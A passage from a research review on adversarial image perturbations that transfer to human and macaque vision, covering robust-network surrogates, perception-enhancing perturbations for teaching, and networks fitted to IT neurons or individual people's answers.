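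The type of adversarial training may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues report that networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations were worse at steering people towards a target than those trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations. They show example pictures but give no numbers for participants' answers.

### Why a robust network's gradient looks meaningful

A standard model's gradient looks like static when displayed as a picture, while a robust model's gradient traces the outlines and parts of the object. Researchers noticed this difference years before anyone properly tested whether robust models resemble human vision. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, observed that claims about robust models' alignment with people rested mostly on such visualisations and that no one had yet done an in-depth study of people.

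The usual explanation starts from how rare natural images are. Almost every possible arrangement of pixel values looks like static, and photographs occupy a thin, smooth surface, called a manifold, within the space of all arrangements. From a photograph of a dog, some directions lead along the surface to other plausible pictures, such as a dog with a longer snout, but the great majority lead off it to a dog covered in noise.

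Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected this picture to robustness. Split the gradient $g$ of a network's output into a part along the surface, $g_{\text{on}}$, and a part perpendicular to it, $g_{\text{off}}$. A very small change $u$ alters the output by about $g \cdot u$. If $u$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared alteration is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If the noise contains only directions that lead off the surface, it is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio of the two is

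$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

A network that hardly reacts to noise off the surface therefore has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface. Following this gradient turns a photograph into other plausible pictures, a change that people can see.

It is less obvious why adversarial training should produce such a network, since it punishes sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a simpler relative of adversarial training, which adds a penalty on the length of the gradient to the ordinary loss $\ell$:

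$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2\,\big]$$

The network must respond to differences along the surface to tell dogs from cats, so shrinking $g_{\text{on}}$ eventually reduces accuracy. Training therefore first removes the perpendicular part, $g_{\text{off}}$, which can shrink without reducing accuracy because no training photograph lies in that direction.

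The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, whose gradient is the list of weights $w$. If training penalizes the size of the weights, it ends with $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the training images. Without the penalty, $w$ could also contain any pattern perpendicular to all the training images. That pattern would not affect the output on any training image, but an attacker could exploit it, and a person looking at the result would see only noise.

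Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on networks trained with several methods, including adversarial training. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Still stronger training also reduced sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy dropped steeply. The researchers then compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to change a noisy picture to make it more plausible. The resemblance was greatest at an intermediate strength of training.

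That hump matches the ranking on people, in which the network trained at a budget of 3 beat those trained at 1 and 10. A budget of 1 may leave too much off-surface sensitivity, and a budget of 10 may remove useful sensitivity, but nobody has measured this on the networks that Gaziv and colleagues used. Srinivas and colleagues also judged resemblance with a measure based on another network, and they saw the decline only on small images. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training makes networks ignore off-surface changes.

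*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find image changes that explain a classifier's decision, because these networks' gradients avoid the "brittle directions" that plain pixel distance favours.

There is evidence that this alignment does not extend far. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) took the whole set of images that a network accepts as members of a category and compared its main directions of variation with those of natural images. The overlap was no better than chance for standard models and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This need not contradict the results on people, because most of the images that a network accepts lie far from any photograph, whereas an image altered by a perturbation of length 30 stays close to the original photograph, where training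 has shaped the gradient. The unconvincing pictures that started from noise fit this explanation, since noise is far from any photograph.

### A useful direction without a shared boundary

A surrogate's gradient can give a direction that changes people's answers even if the surrogate's boundary between categories is in a different place from theirs. Suppose that, along this direction, a robust network switches from "dog" to "cat" at a perturbation length of 12 and a person switches at 25. A perturbation of length 30 changes both answers, although the two disagree at lengths between 12 and 25. Gaziv and colleagues' factor of two looks much like this gap.

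Reznik and colleagues also argue that transfer in general can arise from partial agreement between two systems. Their pictures test this agreement harder because they were designed to make pairs of robust networks disagree. Each of the four networks' preferred label matched people's answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures designed to make that network disagree with another. The majority answer of other participants matched about 86 per cent of the time.

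The figures near 50 per cent are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. On every picture, the two networks being compared favoured different labels, so each answer a person could give matched exactly one of them. Agreement averaged over the four networks therefore had to be 50 per cent, whatever people answered. The experiment could still have shown that one network agreed with people more often than the rest, but it found no such network.

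The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched an individual participant's 67.3 per cent of the time, while two participants' answers matched 81.3 per cent of the time. Robust networks thus have a good deal in common with people, but they also share mistakes that people don't make. The four networks used to generate the pictures were all trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so the result may not fully apply to the $\ell_2$-trained networks that worked best as surrogates.

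### Why the standard model seemed to have no effect

Gaziv and colleagues found almost no effect of a standard model's perturbations, while Veerabadran and colleagues found a small but reliable one, even at a budget of about 3.5. Both results can be right, because comparing two versions of a picture is a far more sensitive test than naming it.

A rough calculation shows how much. Assume that each option gives a person a noisy impression of its strength and that the person picks the strongest. Choosing the predicted picture 56 per cent of the time, as in the paired comparisons, corresponds to a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. Now apply the same shift to naming. A particular wrong category normally attracts about 1.5 per cent of the answers, which puts it 2.17 standard deviations behind the right one. With the shift, its share becomes

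$$\Phi(-2.17 + 0.15) \approx 0.022$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The target's share rises from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent. In the nine-way experiment, the error rate on unaltered photographs alone had a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so a rise of 0.7 points would have gone unnoticed. The real shift was probably smaller still, since people had 200 milliseconds to look and not as long as they wanted.

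Another difference is that Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six standard networks jointly, whereas Gaziv and colleagues attacked one. Targeted perturbations from a single standard network rarely transfer even to other networks, so the null result from Gaziv and colleagues applies to one standard network in a naming task. An ensemble of standard networks might have done better in the same task, though it would have needed a much larger effect to reach 60 per cent. Gaziv and colleagues also did not try an ensemble of robust networks, which might have done better than any single one.

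### Making pictures easier to recognise

Talbot and colleagues computed perturbations to help people recognise pictures. Very few disturbances do this, whereas almost any can make recognition harder, so these perturbations are a useful check on whether a robust surrogate has captured something about human vision.

They first tested whether the network could predict which photographs people find hard. Sixty-two participants sorted photographs into 16 kinds of animal after seeing each one for 17 milliseconds. People made fewer errors on photographs for which the robust network gave the correct category a higher raw score, or logit. When a correct trial was compared with an incorrect one, the photograph from the correct trial had the higher score 72 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

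This single number predicted human errors better than the earlier measures of difficulty tested, such as how early in training a network first learns to classify the photograph. It also beat all of those measures combined, and adding them to it did not improve the predictions. The same score from a standard ResNet-50 was a much worse predictor. Robust networks from early in training already predicted human errors well while still classifying photographs poorly, so general accuracy does not explain the advantage.

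Talbot and colleagues then changed the photographs to raise the score:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; z_y(x+\delta)$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct category $y$. They preferred it to the usual cross-entropy loss because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes confident. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to $z_y$ is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct category, so at $p = 0.99$ it has a hundredth of its maximum size. The derivative of the logit itself is always 1. In a separate test with 20 people and a budget of 10, raising the logit improved accuracy more than lowering the cross-entropy did.

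With a budget of 20, people's accuracy in the main experiment rose from 75 to 84 per cent, cutting their errors by over a third. The gains levelled off as the budget grew and were larger for photographs that the network had scored as difficult. The researchers also tried three conventional enhancements, which were boosting local contrast, evening out lighting and colour, and applying the automatic setting in Adobe's Lightroom. None had a significant effect on accuracy, although on average they changed the photographs by $\ell_2$ lengths of 26 to 106. These results, together with the negligible effect of the standard model's perturbations, rule out a general benefit from sharper or more colourful pictures.

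The perturbations help in different ways in different pictures. Some exaggerate existing markings. In one photograph of an antelope, the perturbation blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it. In another, it added what looked like a whole extra antelope to the foreground. People gave the correct answer more often, but in the last case they were partly responding to an animal that wasn't in the original photograph.

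### Teaching people unfamiliar categories

Talbot and colleagues then used the network as a teaching aid. Participants learned to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of tissue in microscope images of the colon. In the four-category tasks, invented labels such as "Ajax" and "Leda" replaced the real names so that nobody could start with an advantage. Participants completed 128 training trials with feedback, then 40 test trials without it. The test images were always unaltered and randomly chosen.

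The L-WISE method altered the first six of the eight training blocks in two ways:

- It enhanced the pictures, starting with a budget of 8 and halving it after every block.
- It chose easier pictures. The first block drew only on the easiest tenth of each category, as judged by the network's score, and the limit rose by 15 percentage points per block until all pictures were allowed.

Learners who had this help did better in all three tasks. Talbot and colleagues report gains of 58 per cent for moths, 72 per cent for skin lesions and 33 per cent for colon tissue, measured as increases in the margin above chance. Accuracy itself rose from 47 to 60 per cent for moths, from 38 to 47 per cent for skin lesions and from about 64 to 68 per cent for colon tissue. Training also took 20 to 23 per cent less time, with the same number of trials.

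To find out which part of the method produced the gains, the researchers gave other groups either the enhancement or the selection alone. They also ran shuffled versions, which used the same kinds of pictures without the progression from easy to hard.

| Training pictures | Moths: test accuracy (%) | Moths: training time (min) | Skin lesions: test accuracy (%) | Skin lesions: training time (min) |
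|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, random | 47 | 14.0 | 38 | 13.5 |
| Enhanced, fading out | 58 | 11.8 | 45 | 13.1 |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53 | 15.1 | 39 | 13.3 |
| Selected, easy to hard | 49 | 13.9 | 44 | 11.5 |
| Selected, shuffled | 58 | 12.6 | 45 | 11.0 |
| Both (L-WISE) | 60 | 11.1 | 47 | 10.5 |

Enhancement worked better when it faded out gradually, and shuffled enhancement had no significant benefit for skin lesions. Shuffled selection did as well as ordered selection for lesions and clearly better for moths, so the benefit of selection seems to come from seeing easier examples rather than from their order. The full method, which combines enhancement and selection, had the highest accuracy in both tasks, but not significantly higher than fading enhancement or shuffled selection alone. With about 30 people in most groups, the experiment could have missed a modest additional gain.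 The combination also shortened training a little further.

Learners who had the fading enhancement without the selection still did better than the control group on unaltered test pictures of moths and lesions, so their learning carried over from enhanced pictures to ordinary ones. The enhancement visibly enlarged the spots on one moth's wings, which may have shown learners where to look. No group trained on pictures enhanced by a standard model or by conventional software, so the evidence that the enhancement needs a robust surrogate comes from the animal experiment.

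Stronger enhancement did not improve teaching. In a pilot experiment with skin lesions, the budget started at 20, the level that had helped people most with familiar animals, and the learners did no better than the control group on the final test. Talbot and colleagues suspect that the learners had picked up exaggerated features and then failed to find them in ordinary pictures. Large budgets also made benign moles look like similar smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the contrast with an irregular melanoma obvious but hides how much benign moles vary.

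## Surrogates fitted to recorded neurons

Robust networks resemble the ventral stream only as a by-product of their training. To create the resemblance deliberately, researchers fit a network to recordings from neurons and then use it to compute perturbations. They can design these perturbations to produce a pattern of neural activity instead of a category label. Most of the recordings come from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, because activity there predicts primates' object recognition well.

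The method grew out of attempts to control neurons with images. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo fitted a network to neurons in macaque visual cortex and used it to design images that made chosen neurons respond more strongly than hundreds of natural-looking pictures did. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues built on that work in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), testing whether images designed for neurons also change what people report seeing.

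### Turning human faces into monkey faces

Yuan and colleagues recorded from face patches, which are small regions of IT whose neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Their surrogate was a standard ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet and then on extra photographs of human and monkey faces. They fitted a linear readout from its last convolutional layer to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey, which had seen about 1,000 pictures of objects. In simplified form, the predicted response of neuron $n$ is

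$$\hat r_n(x) = \sum_{p}\sum_{c} a_{n,p}\, b_{n,c}\, F_{p,c}(x) + d_n$$

where $F_{p,c}(x)$ is the strength of feature $c$ at position $p$ in the picture. Each neuron has one set of weights for positions ($a$), another for features ($b$) and a constant $d$. Keeping the two sets separate makes the fit feasible. A layer with 49 positions and 2,048 features needs 2,097 such weights per neuron, compared with 100,352 if every feature had its own weight at every position.

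The paper reports that the model predicted about 40 per cent of the variance in responses to new pictures, but it also reports an average correlation of 0.4, which would be only 16 per cent of the variance.

To make a human face look like a monkey face, the researchers averaged the neurons' recorded responses to monkey faces, $\bar r_{\text{monkey}}$, and searched for a perturbation that would produce the same pattern in the model:

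$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\|\hat r(x+\delta) - \bar r_{\text{monkey}}\big\|^2 + V(x+\delta)$$

The term $V$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps fine grain out of the result. A variant of the method drove a single neuron that seemed to respond more strongly to monkey-like features.

They compared the fitted network with several methods that used no neural data:

- blending the picture with the most similar of 250 photographs from the target category, in some cases after shifting, rotating or stretching that photograph to align it;
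- blending it with the output of CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another;
- attacking an ensemble of 14 standard networks that had also learned the two face categories.

Two monkeys looked at the altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each while electrodes recorded from their face patches. A classifier had learned to tell human from monkey faces from the neurons' responses, with about 98 per cent accuracy. It then labelled the responses to the altered pictures. People recruited online saw the pictures for 1.5 seconds and chose between two categories. The researchers also altered monkey faces and patches of noise to look like human faces.

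The table shows how often the target category won at the largest budget, in per cent. The controls include blur, noise and perturbations flipped upside down.

| Intended change | Best method on monkey neurons | Best method on people | Best control on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | CycleGAN, 21 | Fitted network, 64 | 14 |
| Monkey face to human face | Aligned blending, 69 | Aligned blending, 77 | 31 |
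| Noise to human face | Aligned blending, 91 | Blending, 94 | 18 |

In tests on people, the fitted network beat the other methods only when it turned human faces into monkey faces. In the other two directions, simple blending worked best. The 69 per cent result for neurons means little, because blur and other untargeted damage also made the classifier label many monkey faces as human.

The ensemble of 14 standard networks had almost no effect on neurons or people, even at the largest budget. One network with a readout fitted to 22 neurons affected both, which is the best evidence that fitting a surrogate to neurons helps. But the attacks also had different goals, since the ensemble attack raised a category score and the fitted-network attack matched an average pattern of responses. Matching average features also works on people when the surrogate is a robust network that wasn't fitted to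 neural data. Yuan and colleagues did not try matching the average features of their ResNet-101 without the readout, so some of the gain may come from the goal rather than the neurons.

The fitted network also affected people more than it affected the neurons it was built to control. Its best variant changed 64 per cent of people's answers to "monkey", but the classifier labelled only 19 per cent of the neural responses as responses to a monkey face. A picture can evidently change people's answers without putting the recorded neurons into the intended state. Even so, pictures that shifted the neurons further tended to mislead more people.

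### Visible changes and two answer buttons

The average squared change per pixel ranged from 200 to 800, a root-mean-square change of about 14 to 28 levels out of 255. Yuan and colleagues used grey pictures, so they count one value per pixel when converting this to an $\ell_2$ length, and their formula gives 12 to 25. Counting three colour values per pixel, as the other experiments on people usually do, gives 22 to 43.

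They considered the smallest of these changes barely perceptible and the largest easily perceptible. Veerabadran and colleagues object that the changes were not subtle, so participants could make an educated guess at how others would answer. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, write that anyone with a perturbation budget above about 20 can change people's answers without a model, by pasting in a target object.

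Blending succeeded in two of the three directions, which supports this second objection. The objection is weaker for human faces turned into monkey faces. In that direction, the fitted network did significantly better than blending at the same budgets, and visibility alone can't explain the difference.

Someone who sees a face halfway between human and monkey and has only two buttons will press each about half the time, so a 50 per cent success rate requires only that the pictures be ambiguous. On this reading, the 64 per cent is 14 points above what ambiguity alone would produce. The researchers estimated that the fitted network's best variant reached 50 per cent at an average squared change of 750, or a length of about 42 in colour terms. In the nine-way animal task, the robust surrogate moved 60 per cent of answers to the target at a length of 30, after a much shorter look. The pictures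 and tasks differed, but these results don't suggest that fitting a standard network to 22 neurons gives a better surrogate than adversarial training does.

### The monkeys' own choices

The monkeys in this experiment only had to keep their eyes on a point, so their behaviour doesn't show what they saw. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), includes a test of monkeys' choices. Two monkeys learned to sort human from monkey faces on a touchscreen with about 95 per cent accuracy. Altered human faces then appeared in a small share of trials, and the monkeys touched the "monkey" button for 56 and 46 per cent of those with the largest changes. People did so for 24 per cent, compared with 2 to 6 per cent for the control pictures.

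The monkeys' rates are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the experimenters rewarded choices on altered pictures at random, so the monkeys had no reason to try hard. The evidence against pure guessing is that the monkeys chose "monkey" less often for control pictures, which also earned random rewards, and that their choices varied widely from one altered picture to another.

One of the monkeys then trained for a month on altered faces, with rewards for identifying the original category. Its error rate on new altered human faces fell from 48 to 10 per cent, and on altered monkey faces from 23 to 7 per cent. The altered faces must therefore have kept enough information about the originals for the monkey to learn to use it. A simple rule such as "strange-looking faces are human" would not have lowered both error rates.

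The early version also tested whether perturbations made with a model of one monkey's neurons carried over to other monkeys. At the largest perturbation budget, the classifier labelled 32 per cent of that monkey's responses as "monkey face", compared with 35 and 38 per cent for two others. What the model had learned about these neurons apparently wasn't specific to one brain.

These numbers may be unreliable because the two versions of the paper give different results for how large a change is necessary. In the early version, an average squared change of 100 misled the neuron-based classifier about a third of the time, while in the later version a change of 800 misled it about a fifth of the time. The later version also omits the monkeys' choices, so only the early version supports the claim that the pictures fooled monkeys.

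### How sensitive single sites are

Guo and colleagues worked with much smaller perturbations and asked whether neurons in IT are harder to disturb than the units of an artificial network. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT of a macaque. A site is the spot around one electrode, which usually picks up several neurons. For each site they defined the sensitivity as the largest change in response that any perturbation of a given length can cause, averaged over pictures and divided by the site's normal variation:

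$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts spikes per second and a network's arbitrary units on the same scale.

For a network, projected gradient descent finds the maximum directly. For the monkey, the researchers used a robust ResNet-50 with a readout for the 21 sites. Each day for six days, they computed perturbations on the current model, showed the perturbed pictures to the monkey among unaltered ones, and refitted the whole network to the new responses. The effect of perturbations of length 1 on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The model was still imperfect, so the sites may be more sensitive than measured.

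A neuron's spike count varies between presentations of the same picture, so averaging the absolute differences would give a positive number even for a perturbation that had no effect. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted and as negative otherwise, so that noise alone would average out to zero.

The monkey's IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50. But units in two networks adversarially trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

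Small perturbations also changed which categories the sites responded to most. The researchers took pictures from the category that a site responded to least and perturbed them to raise its response. With perturbations of average length 4, the site responded as strongly as it did to its favourite category. At a length of 10, the responses averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category. The perturbed pictures usually still did not look like the favourite category. For example, a site that normally fires for pressure gauges could fire even more for a perturbed picture that still looked like a dog.

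The only test with people measured whether they could detect the perturbations. Fifty participants saw two pictures in quick succession and reported whether they were identical. With perturbations of length 1, they were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were not asked what the pictures showed, so the experiment did not test whether perturbations aimed at IT change how people categorise pictures.

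Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that vision seems robust but depends on such sensitive neurons. They suggested that either recognition is less robust than it seems or some later process corrects the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox if IT represents categories across many neurons together, because a system can be robust even if its parts are not.

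A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the brain judges a category from the average of $m$ independent sites, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt m$. A perturbation that shifts one site by $3\sigma$ and leaves the rest alone moves the average by $3\sigma/m$, which is

$$\frac{3\sigma/m}{\sigma/\sqrt m} = \frac{3}{\sqrt m}$$

of its standard deviations. With 100 sites that is 0.3, and with 10,000 it is 0.03. An attack on recognition therefore has to move many neurons in a coordinated way, which attacks on single sites don't attempt. Lonnqvist and colleagues do assume that the monkey would still have recognised the pictures, which nobody tested.

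### Training the whole network to match IT

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) retrained entire networks so that a late stage matched recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of six macaques, while keeping the networks accurate at recognising objects. This changes more of the network than fitting a readout for a few sites does. The networks' similarity to IT varied with the training conditions, and the researchers checked it on animals whose recordings they had not used for training.

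The more a network resembled IT, the better its behaviour matched people's. The networks also became harder to attack. Because the researchers raised the similarity themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of ready-made networks. The gains carried over to pictures with different statistics but not to categories of object missing from the IT recordings. A surrogate built this way might therefore need recordings for each kind of object it is used to alter.

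Dapello and colleagues measured the networks' robustness by attacking them and compared their recognition behaviour with people's, but did not show people the perturbations. The networks are plausible surrogates because they combine neural similarity, human-like behaviour and some robustness, but it is unknown how perturbations made with them would affect people's judgements. *Monkey upload* (2026) extends the approach by matching several stages of a network to macaque visual cortex, again to improve robustness.

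The relationship may not hold in reverse. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT, and found them no more similar to the brain than other networks. Guo and colleagues had reached a different conclusion when choosing a network to fit to their IT sites. They compared candidates on overall similarity to IT, how well a linear readout predicted responses, and how well perturbations computed on the unfitted network changed the responses of IT neurons. The same layer of a ResNet-50, adversarially trained at a budget of 2, was best on all three. The perturbation test seemed to separate the candidates most clearly.

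### Steering several sites at once

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used that same layer and training budget to control groups of IT sites. They wanted to push a group's activity in a chosen direction without disturbing it in any other. They ran six experiments in three macaques, usually with about ten sites at a time, and each experiment took two days:

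1. On the first day, they recorded the sites' responses to 10,000 to 11,000 ImageNet photographs, showing each one twice.
2. Overnight, they fitted a readout from the robust network to the sites. They then chose new photographs and computed a separate perturbation for each photograph and each intended direction.
3. On the second day, they showed the monkey the unaltered and perturbed versions in random order, typically 40 times each, and compared the responses.

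A direction specifies how much each site's response should change relative to the others. The simplest direction raises one site's response and leaves the rest alone. To compare sites with different firing rates, the researchers rescaled the responses so that ordinary photographs produced a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They call this unit $\sigma$, and a range of about $4\sigma$ covers nearly all normal responses.

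Let $\Delta$ be the change in the responses of $n$ sites when the perturbed picture replaces the original, and let $\hat u$ be the intended direction, written as a list of length 1. The movement along the intended direction and the movement off it are

$$\text{along} = \Delta\cdot\hat u, \qquad \text{off} = \frac{\big\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\big\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Dividing the length of the unwanted movement by $\sqrt{n-1}$ gives a typical side effect per direction, so a larger group doesn't automatically look worse. Suppose a perturbation moves a group of ten sites by $3\sigma$ in the intended direction and by $1\sigma$ in each of the nine others. The unwanted movement has a total length of $\sqrt{9}\,\sigma = 3\sigma$, which becomes $1\sigma$ after dividing by $\sqrt{9}$. The ratio of intended effect to side effects is then 3 to 1.

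The search minimised

$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta\cdot\hat u}{1000}\Big)^2 + 10^6\,\max(0,\;\text{off}-b)$$

with $\Delta$ predicted by the model. A movement of $1000\sigma$ is out of reach, so the first term always rewards going further. The second term is zero until the predicted side effects exceed an allowance $b$, which the researchers set between 0.1 and $0.5\sigma$. The objective limits disturbance in the brain but has no term for the size of the change to the picture.

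In one experiment, the researchers targeted three of seven sites in turn. The targeted sites' responses shifted by 5.4, 3.8 and $3.5\sigma$ on average, while those of the other sites usually changed little. The first site normally fired between 54 and 294 times per second, depending on the photograph, and the perturbed photographs raised its average to 514.

Four further experiments targeted mixed directions involving several sites. The average movement along the intended direction was $2.7\sigma$, about 2.6 times the side effects on the same picture. The ratio rose to 4.9 when the researchers first averaged the changes over all pictures, because the side effects pointed different ways on different pictures and partly cancelled. Whether the brain benefits from this cancellation depends on whether later areas average over a second or more of viewing.

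The choice of directions probably inflates the $2.7\sigma$ average. The model ranked 637 possible directions by how far it predicted the neurons could be moved along each. Three of the four experiments used the top eight directions and the bottom two, so most of the directions in the average had large predicted shifts. Only the fourth sampled evenly from the whole ranking.

### Simulated natural viewing

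The eyes normally jump to a new spot several times a second, and each jump gives IT a new picture. Gaziv and colleagues imitated these jumps with 12 scenes photographed on a smartphone. They cut eight sections from each scene and showed them in a fixed order, for about 180 milliseconds each, with 20-millisecond gaps.

The researchers chose the logo of their university, MIT, as the target. They split it into 11 columns and treated each column as a direction for a group of six sites. When averaged over all the sections, the recorded changes formed a recognisable logo. The typical movement was $2.9\sigma$, compared with $3.2\sigma$ for the usual laboratory presentation, a difference that was not significant.

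The monkeys still kept their eyes on one point, and the researchers knew every section in advance. For a person looking around freely, a device would have to predict the next view and compute a new perturbation for it in time. Adding a single fixed pattern to every picture seems unlikely to work instead, because the model predicted that such a pattern would have no consistent effect.

### Why the model promises too much

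The model predicted average movements of roughly 4 to $10\sigma$, depending on the direction, far larger than those measured in the neurons. The side effects were about $1\sigma$, at least twice the allowed amount. The model ranked the directions mostly correctly, although using the easiest and hardest ones made this easier.

Gaziv and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Each monkey's brain may have peculiarities that no common network captures, the network may be a wrong model of the ventral stream, or the readout may fit the sites poorly. They tested the last possibility by replacing the monkey with units taken from the network itself, which made the underlying model correct and left only the readout to be learned. The ratio of intended effect to side effects was still five times lower than predicted, even when they fitted the readout on as many pictures as ImageNet contains.

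Optimisation makes a readout's errors worse. A readout that is accurate on average still overestimates the effects of some perturbations and underestimates others, and a search for the largest predicted effect favours those it overestimates. An attack on a single network exploits errors peculiar to that network for the same reason. Recording responses to perturbed pictures and refitting the model would expose many of these errors. Guo and colleagues did this every day, whereas Gaziv and colleagues fitted each model once, using only natural photographs.

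Yuan and colleagues give another reason to refit. They fitted readouts from eight networks, including a vision transformer and VOneNet, and found that predictions were much worse for kinds of picture left out of the fit. Readouts did about as badly when they went from one kind of unaltered picture to another as they did with altered faces.

### From neurons to perception and from monkeys to people

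The 2025 experiments show that a fitted robust network can be used to steer a small group of IT sites with considerable precision. The monkeys only had to hold their gaze, so the experiments don't show whether they saw anything different. Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at the pictures and didn't test it.

If the description is right, it suggests that many states of IT can accompany the same percept, as the researchers propose. That would be a problem for anyone who wants a surrogate for changing people's answers, since a perturbation could have its full intended effect on the recorded neurons without changing perception. The researchers also measured side effects only at the ten or so recorded sites, and nobody knows how the rest of IT's roughly 10 million neurons responded.

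The choice of target may explain why the same kind of surrogate can give such different results. The perturbations that changed people's category reports pushed a robust network towards a category, so they could include any feature the network uses to recognise that category. A direction defined by ten arbitrary sites may not correspond to any category or to anything a person could name.

The 2025 experiments also used each fitted model only on the monkey whose neurons it was fitted to, so they don't show whether the effects transfer to other monkeys or to people. Yuan and colleagues tested transfer to people and found that pictures designed for monkey neurons changed people's answers. But monkeys and people differ in their experience of each other's faces, and in the early version of the paper, the same pictures misled the monkeys about twice as often as they misled people.

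Researchers don't yet know whether neural data improve a surrogate that is already robust. Yuan and colleagues fitted a standard network, and the groups that fitted robust ones did not ask people what they saw. To find out, researchers would have to show people perturbations from one robust network before and after fitting it to IT, with the same target categories and pixel budget.

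## Surrogates fitted to individual people's answers

Neural recordings come mostly from monkeys with implanted electrodes, whereas people can give thousands of answers to pictures online. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted surrogates to such answers, first for a large group and then for each person in it. They then used two people's models to generate images that those two should interpret differently. This worked slightly better than chance, and the images were ambiguous from the start.

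### Digits on which two classifiers disagree

The images imitate MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 × 28 pixels. To make an image that lies between 3 and 7, Wei and colleagues looked for one that one classifier labels "3" and another labels "7", a kind of image that other researchers had used to test models against each other. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} H\big(p_k,\, q_k\big)$$

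Here $p_k$ stands for the probabilities that classifier $k$ assigns to the ten digits, $q_k$ for the intended probabilities, and $H$ for the cross-entropy. If $q_1$ puts everything on 3 and $q_2$ everything on 7, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_1(3|x) - \log p_2(7|x)$$

The two classifiers' cross-entropy losses, with 3 as the first one's target and 7 as the second's, add up to 0.21 if each gives its own target a probability of 0.9. They add up to 4.6 if both give 3 a probability of 0.99 and the second gives 7 the remaining 0.01. Half of the 20,000 images came from disagreements between two classifiers. For the other half, a single classifier had to divide its probability evenly between two digits.

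Lowering this loss by changing pixels freely tends to produce noise that people can't read, so the researchers added a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. It had learned from MNIST what digits look like. The two parts combine through Bayes' rule. The probability of an image $x$ given the intended labels $y$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y|x)$, so its logarithm has the gradient

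$$\nabla_x \log p(x|y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y|x)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, which makes the image more like a digit, and the classifiers supply the second. In practice, the program takes one denoising step $D$ and then moves the image a little way down the gradient of the loss:

$$x_{t-1} = D(x_t) - \gamma \nabla_{x_t} \mathcal{L}$$

The researchers also asked people directly whether earlier generated images were digits. They trained a small network on the answers of 276 people, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of people who said yes. This network helped guide the generation and filter the results. An image made from a disagreement stayed in the set only if both classifiers gave their intended labels, with a top probability above 0.9, and the network predicted that more than half of people would call it a digit.

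In other experiments, adversarial training kept the changes plausible by altering the network. A diffusion model instead moves the image back towards plausible pictures after every step, without changing the classifier. None of the five classifiers in this study had adversarial training, yet images made with them influenced people. The drawback is that there is no perturbation budget, because the image does not start as a picture of anything.

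### Which classifiers influenced people

Four hundred people each named the digit in 500 images by pressing one of ten buttons, with no time limit. The researchers excluded 154 people who got fewer than 70 per cent of the attention checks right. That left 246 people, 116,715 trials and 19,943 images, or about six answers per image.

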